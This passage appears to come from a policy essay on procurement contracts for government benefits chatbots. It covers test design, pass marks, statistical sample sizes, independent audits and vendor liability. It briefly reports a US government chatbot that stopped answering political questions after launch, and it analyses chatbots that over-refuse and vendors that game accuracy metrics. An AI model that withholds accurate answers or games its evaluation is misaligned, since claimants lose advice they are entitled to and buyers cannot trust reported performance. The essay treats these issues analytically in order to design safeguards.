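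An accuracy figure also depends on which questions it counts. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* reported that the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer.

An overall reliability figure can also hide poor performance on one subject. The magazine Tax Adviser reported that a small test of tax questions by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found GOV.UK Chat to be less than 90% reliable. Asked about someone with a £33,000 pension, the chatbot answered that they would not have to repay their winter fuel payment. Whether they would depends on their total taxable income, which may include more than the pension. The chatbot later pointed to the right guidance, but a reader might have stopped at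 the first sentence. A contract has to specify whether such an answer counts as wrong.

### Disclosure of definitions and results

Disclosure takes the buyer little effort because the vendor does the work, but on its own it may produce little useful information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. The form has 23 open questions, including how the vendor measures performance and how well the system performs. Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a metric without giving a number. None of the reported tests used public data. For example, one vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

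Vendors told the researchers that competitors could use public records requests to get anything the vendors wrote, which particularly worried small firms without legal staff. Many vendors also build on another company's model and can't see how it works. But they most wanted to protect their methods, such as their prompts. A buyer can ask for results without asking for methods: how many questions the vendor tested, how many answers were right, partly right, wrong or declined, and how many times the vendor ran the test. A firm that builds on someone else's model can count these for its own finished product.

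Open questions tend to get vague replies, so the form should have boxes for those numbers. Kuehnert and colleagues propose studying whether more specific rules work better, and mention New York City's bias audit law, which prescribes metrics.

A demand for all results is harder to enforce because a buyer can't see a test that the vendor never mentions. The buyer could accept only tests that the vendor registers with the buyer in advance and runs on questions it has not used before. The vendor could still practise in private, but it couldn't take a test five times and submit the best result. Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to use the sheets to start a conversation, and to add independent audits, pilots or tests of their own.

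### Standards for one sector

With a sector standard, each office would not have to invent its own metric. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) allows specifications for whole sectors as well as metrics for particular kinds of system, and names biometric systems as a possible subject. Face recognition would be the easiest place to start because it already has agreed error rates.

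The gap would be harder to close for benefits advice. A chatbot that only answers general questions may not count as high-risk, and then the Act's accuracy standard would not bind its vendor. Standards also take years to develop, and vendors' experts help write them.

A standard could define wrong, incomplete and declined answers but leave the pass mark to buyers, since no single pass mark would suit every office. Vendors' figures would then be comparable as long as they came from the same questions.

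### Tests by an independent body

An outside tester has less reason than the vendor to want a high score. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) let the buyer audit a supplier once per calendar year or after a substantial modification, and hire an independent auditor to do it. The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. If the audit finds defects, the supplier must fix them within a reasonable period set by the buyer or be in default. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions.

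A change that the supplier planned in its original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, just as under the AI Act. A supplier that replaces the underlying language model every few months could claim that exception, so a chatbot contract should require a new test whenever the model changes.

The office has to give even an independent tester a protocol along with the questions, because the score depends on how the test is run. In Vals AI's June 2026 study, models met 28.2% of the criteria on average when they had to answer in one go without searching the web, and 58.4% when they could search and ask the claimant follow-up questions. An independent tester could honestly report either figure.

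American agencies might eventually be able to use NIST's blind tests for this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that NIST plans to extend the programme to language systems.

### Liability for misleading figures

Consumer protection agencies can act against a vendor for a misleading figure after the sale, as the FTC did with Workado. A contract can make the figure in the bid a warranty, so that the office doesn't have to rely on a regulator.

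A penalty deters a vendor that cares only about money if it exceeds the gain from the misleading figure divided by the chance of detection. If an inflated score is worth €200,000 in profit and the office has a one-in-four chance of noticing, the penalty has to exceed €800,000. If testing raises the chance to 80%, anything above €250,000 is enough. A small firm may be unable to pay the larger penalty, so an office that wants small bidders should spend more on testing and set lower penalties.

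Vendors can fairly object that an honest figure may fail a retest by chance, so the contract can allow for some difference between the two results. If a vendor reports that 2% of answers were wrong on 1,000 questions, and the office finds 3% on 1,000 similar ones, chance could explain the difference, but it probably couldn't explain a result of 3.5%. The vendor should be strictly liable only for facts it controls, such as how many tests it ran and on which questions.

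The Commission's model clauses need an addition. They make the supplier cover third-party claims over intellectual property, data protection and "equivalent rights", a list that probably excludes claims from people who lost money by following wrong advice.

### Monitoring after purchase

Test results apply only to the version tested. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, and at first it contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it had stopped answering some political questions by 1 October. A launch-day test would have been out of date within two days. Declining more questions might even lower the chatbot's error rate.

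Complaints are a poor substitute for retesting, because people often don't know that an answer was wrong. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that incorrect answers from the US tax agency's chatbots could lead people to file incorrect returns. Some might learn of the mistake only when the agency writes to them.

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) proposes contract terms for AI in public spaces that would also suit a chatbot: an update schedule, triggers for pausing the system or returning to an earlier version, and fresh authorisation if its scope changes. The triggers need numerical thresholds. Suppose the office asks the chatbot 300 new questions every month and raises an alarm at 12 or more wrong answers. If the true error rate is still 2%, a false alarm occurs in about 2% of months. The monthly test has about a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 6%, but only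 about a 20% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. Over a year, a chatbot that hasn't changed has roughly a one in five chance of at least one false alarm. An alarm should therefore lead to a full retest rather than immediate termination, with the chatbot paused if the errors are serious.

### A model requirement for a benefits chatbot

An office whose chatbot answers claimants directly could put these terms in its call for bids. The numbers are examples.

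1. **Property.** The chatbot gives claimants correct information about their benefits. The law in force on the day of the test decides what is correct, and overrides any leaflet.
2. **Test set.** The office selects 1,000 questions from the past year's calls and messages and removes personal details. The chatbot should answer 800 of them. It should refer the other 200 to staff, because they require the claimant's file or an official's judgement. Two benefits specialists agree on the right response to each question, with its legal source. Bidders do not see the questions before the test.
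3. **Protocol.** The office tests the version that claimants will use, with the same settings, and asks each question once. The tester plays the claimant and answers any follow-up questions from a fixed list of facts. Two specialists grade each conversation without knowing the vendor's name, and a third settles disagreements.
4. **Metrics.** An answer is *wrong* if it contains a false statement, or omits a condition, that could change what the claimant does or receives, even if the rest is right. Any definite answer to a question for staff is also wrong. An answer is *incomplete* if it omits something else on the specialists' list, and *correct* if it has no such fault. A *referral* sends the claimant to staff without answering. The office counts wrong answers among all 1,000 questions and correct answers among the 800.
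5. **Pass mark.** At most 20 wrong answers, and at least 600 correct ones.

Under these definitions, the answer about the £33,000 pension would be wrong, because the missing condition could cost the claimant money. The separate group of questions for staff resembles the approach of *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test in which some questions have no correct option. A refusal counts as appropriate on those questions and as false on the others.

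Three hypothetical chatbots show how the two marks work together.

| | Guesser | Refuser | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of 800 answerable questions: correct | 740 | 300 | 650 |
| incomplete | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| wrong | 40 | 2 | 10 |
| referred to staff | 0 | 498 | 110 |
| Of 200 questions for staff: referred | 60 | 200 | 192 |
| answered, so wrong | 140 | 0 | 8 |
| All wrong answers (at most 20) | 180 | 2 | 18 |
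| Result | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The refuser fails because it answers only 300 questions correctly. A vendor that tested only the answerable questions would rank the guesser first, with 92.5% correct compared with 81.3% for the middle chatbot. Real models may well resemble the guesser. In Majithia, Shinde and colleagues' *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), 11 models rarely declined questions about UK government services, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that more accurate models were not better at declining.

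The limit of 20 is based on the assumption that the office has put the same questions to its own staff and found that they get about 3% wrong. A chatbot with a true error rate of 3% would pass only about 3% of the time. One with an error rate of 2% would pass 56% of the time, and one with an error rate of 1% would almost always pass. The chatbot therefore has to be clearly better than the staff, and a vendor that wants to pass comfortably needs an error rate well below 2%.

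Another office's staff might do much worse. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. Denials are decisions rather than advice, but the estimate is a reason not to assume that staff are nearly always right. Where service is poor, a 2% limit could exclude a chatbot that would improve it. Every current product might also fail the test, in which case the office could restrict the chatbot to simpler subjects, such as payment dates, and test it on those.

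### How many questions are enough?

| Questions | Wrong answers | What the result supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | An error rate below about 10% |
| 300 | 0 | An error rate below about 1% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2%, plus or minus 0.9 points |
| 4,000 | 80 | 2%, plus or minus 0.4 points |

If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so a clean run of 300 supports a rate below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean run is three divided by the number of questions. The pilot in All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* had 30 expert-checked questions. A test of that size can reveal where models fail, but even a perfect score would support only an error rate below 10%. The figures in the table assume that the questions are a random sample of what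 claimants ask.

Grading takes most of the staff time. If each question takes 15 minutes (five to ask it and five for each of two graders), 1,000 questions take 250 hours per bidder, or more than six weeks of one person's work. The office can save time with a first round of 100 questions that eliminates any chatbot with six or more wrong answers. This would remove about 94% of chatbots with a true error rate of 10%, but only about 2% of those with a rate of 2%. If two of five bidders go on to the full test, the total falls from 1,250 hours to 625.

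Software can play the claimant, and in Vals AI's study the model in that role followed its instructions 99.89% of the time. Grading is harder to automate. The best AI grader agreed with experts on 80.6% of 124 criteria, and it marked 15 of the 82 that the experts had passed as failures. At that error rate, a chatbot that was wrong 2% of the time would appear to be wrong about 20% of the time. Even at recognising refusals, the AI judge in AbstentionBench was only 88% accurate. Until AI graders improve, people have to make the final grading decisions when the pass mark is this strict.

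### Should the test questions be secret?

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, keeping test questions private reduces the risk that a model has trained on them. But a vendor can't contest a result it can't examine, a complaint small software companies made about GSA's June draft.

That complaint is strongest when the pass mark is strict, because answer keys contain mistakes. If the specialists got 2% of the 1,000 answers wrong, a perfect chatbot would be marked wrong on 20 questions, the maximum allowed. Vendors therefore need a way to challenge individual questions.

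Existing benchmarks offer a compromise by making some questions public and keeping others private. Majithia and colleagues divided about 22,000 questions into three public sets and one private set. Better Government Lab's *SNAP scenarios* publishes most of its questions and keeps back 270, which others can request if they suspect that models have trained on the public ones. Comparing a model's scores on the public and private questions can expose tuning to the public ones. With 500 questions in each set and scores between 80% and 85%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points.

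The benefits office would probably do best to keep the test secret until vendors have taken it, then disclose part of it. The office would publish its definitions, its grading guide and 100 practice questions with the call for bids. After grading, it would show each vendor the answers it had marked wrong, along with its own answers and the legal sources. The vendor would have, say, 20 working days to object before the office awarded the contract. Both sides would agree beforehand on a third party, such as a retired benefits judge, who would see the full test and rule on disputes.

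The office would then retire the questions it had disclosed. For a vendor near the pass mark, that would be a few dozen, which are easy to replace. Publishing the whole test a year later would also let claimants' groups and journalists check it, but the office would then need 1,000 new questions. At half an hour each, writing and checking them would take 500 hours.

If the chatbot runs on the vendor's computers, the first test exposes the questions to the vendor, so the contract should forbid it from keeping them or training on them. An office that doubts it can enforce this ban should use new questions for every test that decides a contract.

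### Will the metric become a target?

Goodhart's law applies to contracts too, because vendors may find ways to raise the metric without giving better advice. The model requirement blocks some of the easy ones, because refusing more questions lowers the number of correct answers and longer answers give the graders more statements to find fault with. Others remain, such as tuning the chatbot to last year's most common questions, so the office should keep drawing new questions from real calls. It should also track outcomes outside the test, such as how many claimants appeal after following the chatbot's advice.

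A target can also be wrong from the start. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles charities 45 difficult SNAP questions, most of them with suggestions from a simulated chatbot. Without suggestions, caseworkers got 49% right.

| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 57% |
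| 80% to 93% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 76% |

Caseworkers with near-perfect chatbots scored only three points higher than the middle group, partly because they often ignored correct suggestions. The middle group had only 17 people, so the exact difference is uncertain. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds. If staff will read the chatbot's answers before claimants do, the office should measure the accuracy of staff who use it. The office may gain more from training them than from setting a stricter pass mark for the chatbot.

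Fixed test questions go out of date, as Majithia and colleagues warn about their own. Vals AI archived the first version of its benefits test, from June 2026, and was running a new one by October. An office should therefore date every question and review the answer key whenever the law changes, but it can keep the same metrics.

### Small vendors and inexperienced buyers

Testing can shut out small vendors if they have to pay for it. Under the model requirement, the office writes, runs and grades the test, and the vendor only has to supply a working chatbot. Offices can also share the work. If 50 offices that apply the same benefits law split the 250 hours for one product, each contributes five hours. Sharing is harder where rules differ locally. Vals AI found that models did badly on questions that depended on the procedures of a particular state, county or office, so each office would still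 need some questions of its own.

Buyers may lack the skill to write any of this. The EU's model clauses leave the accuracy annex empty, and EIPA's *Beyond the Buzzwords* points out that procurement officers still have to turn the clauses into technical specifications themselves. Sanchez-Graells argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses can't go much further without serious investment in a library of worked-out options for each annex.

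This seems right and is the best answer to the objection. A benefits office already knows benefits law, which is most of what it needs to write the questions. The statistics are the same for every office, so a central body could work them out once for the offices to copy.

### Who could act first?

Buyers could close the gap through their contracts without a new law. A European procurement office can fill in the accuracy annex for its next tender, and a US agency can ask for specific scores under M-26-04. Each contract binds only one vendor, but other offices could copy its definitions and practice questions.

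The Commission could help public buyers quickly by adding completed annexes to its model clauses for common purchases, starting with chatbots and fraud detection. The clauses are a working document that it can revise without legislation. CEN and CENELEC could also set metrics for particular systems, but their accuracy standard will come too late for offices buying this year.
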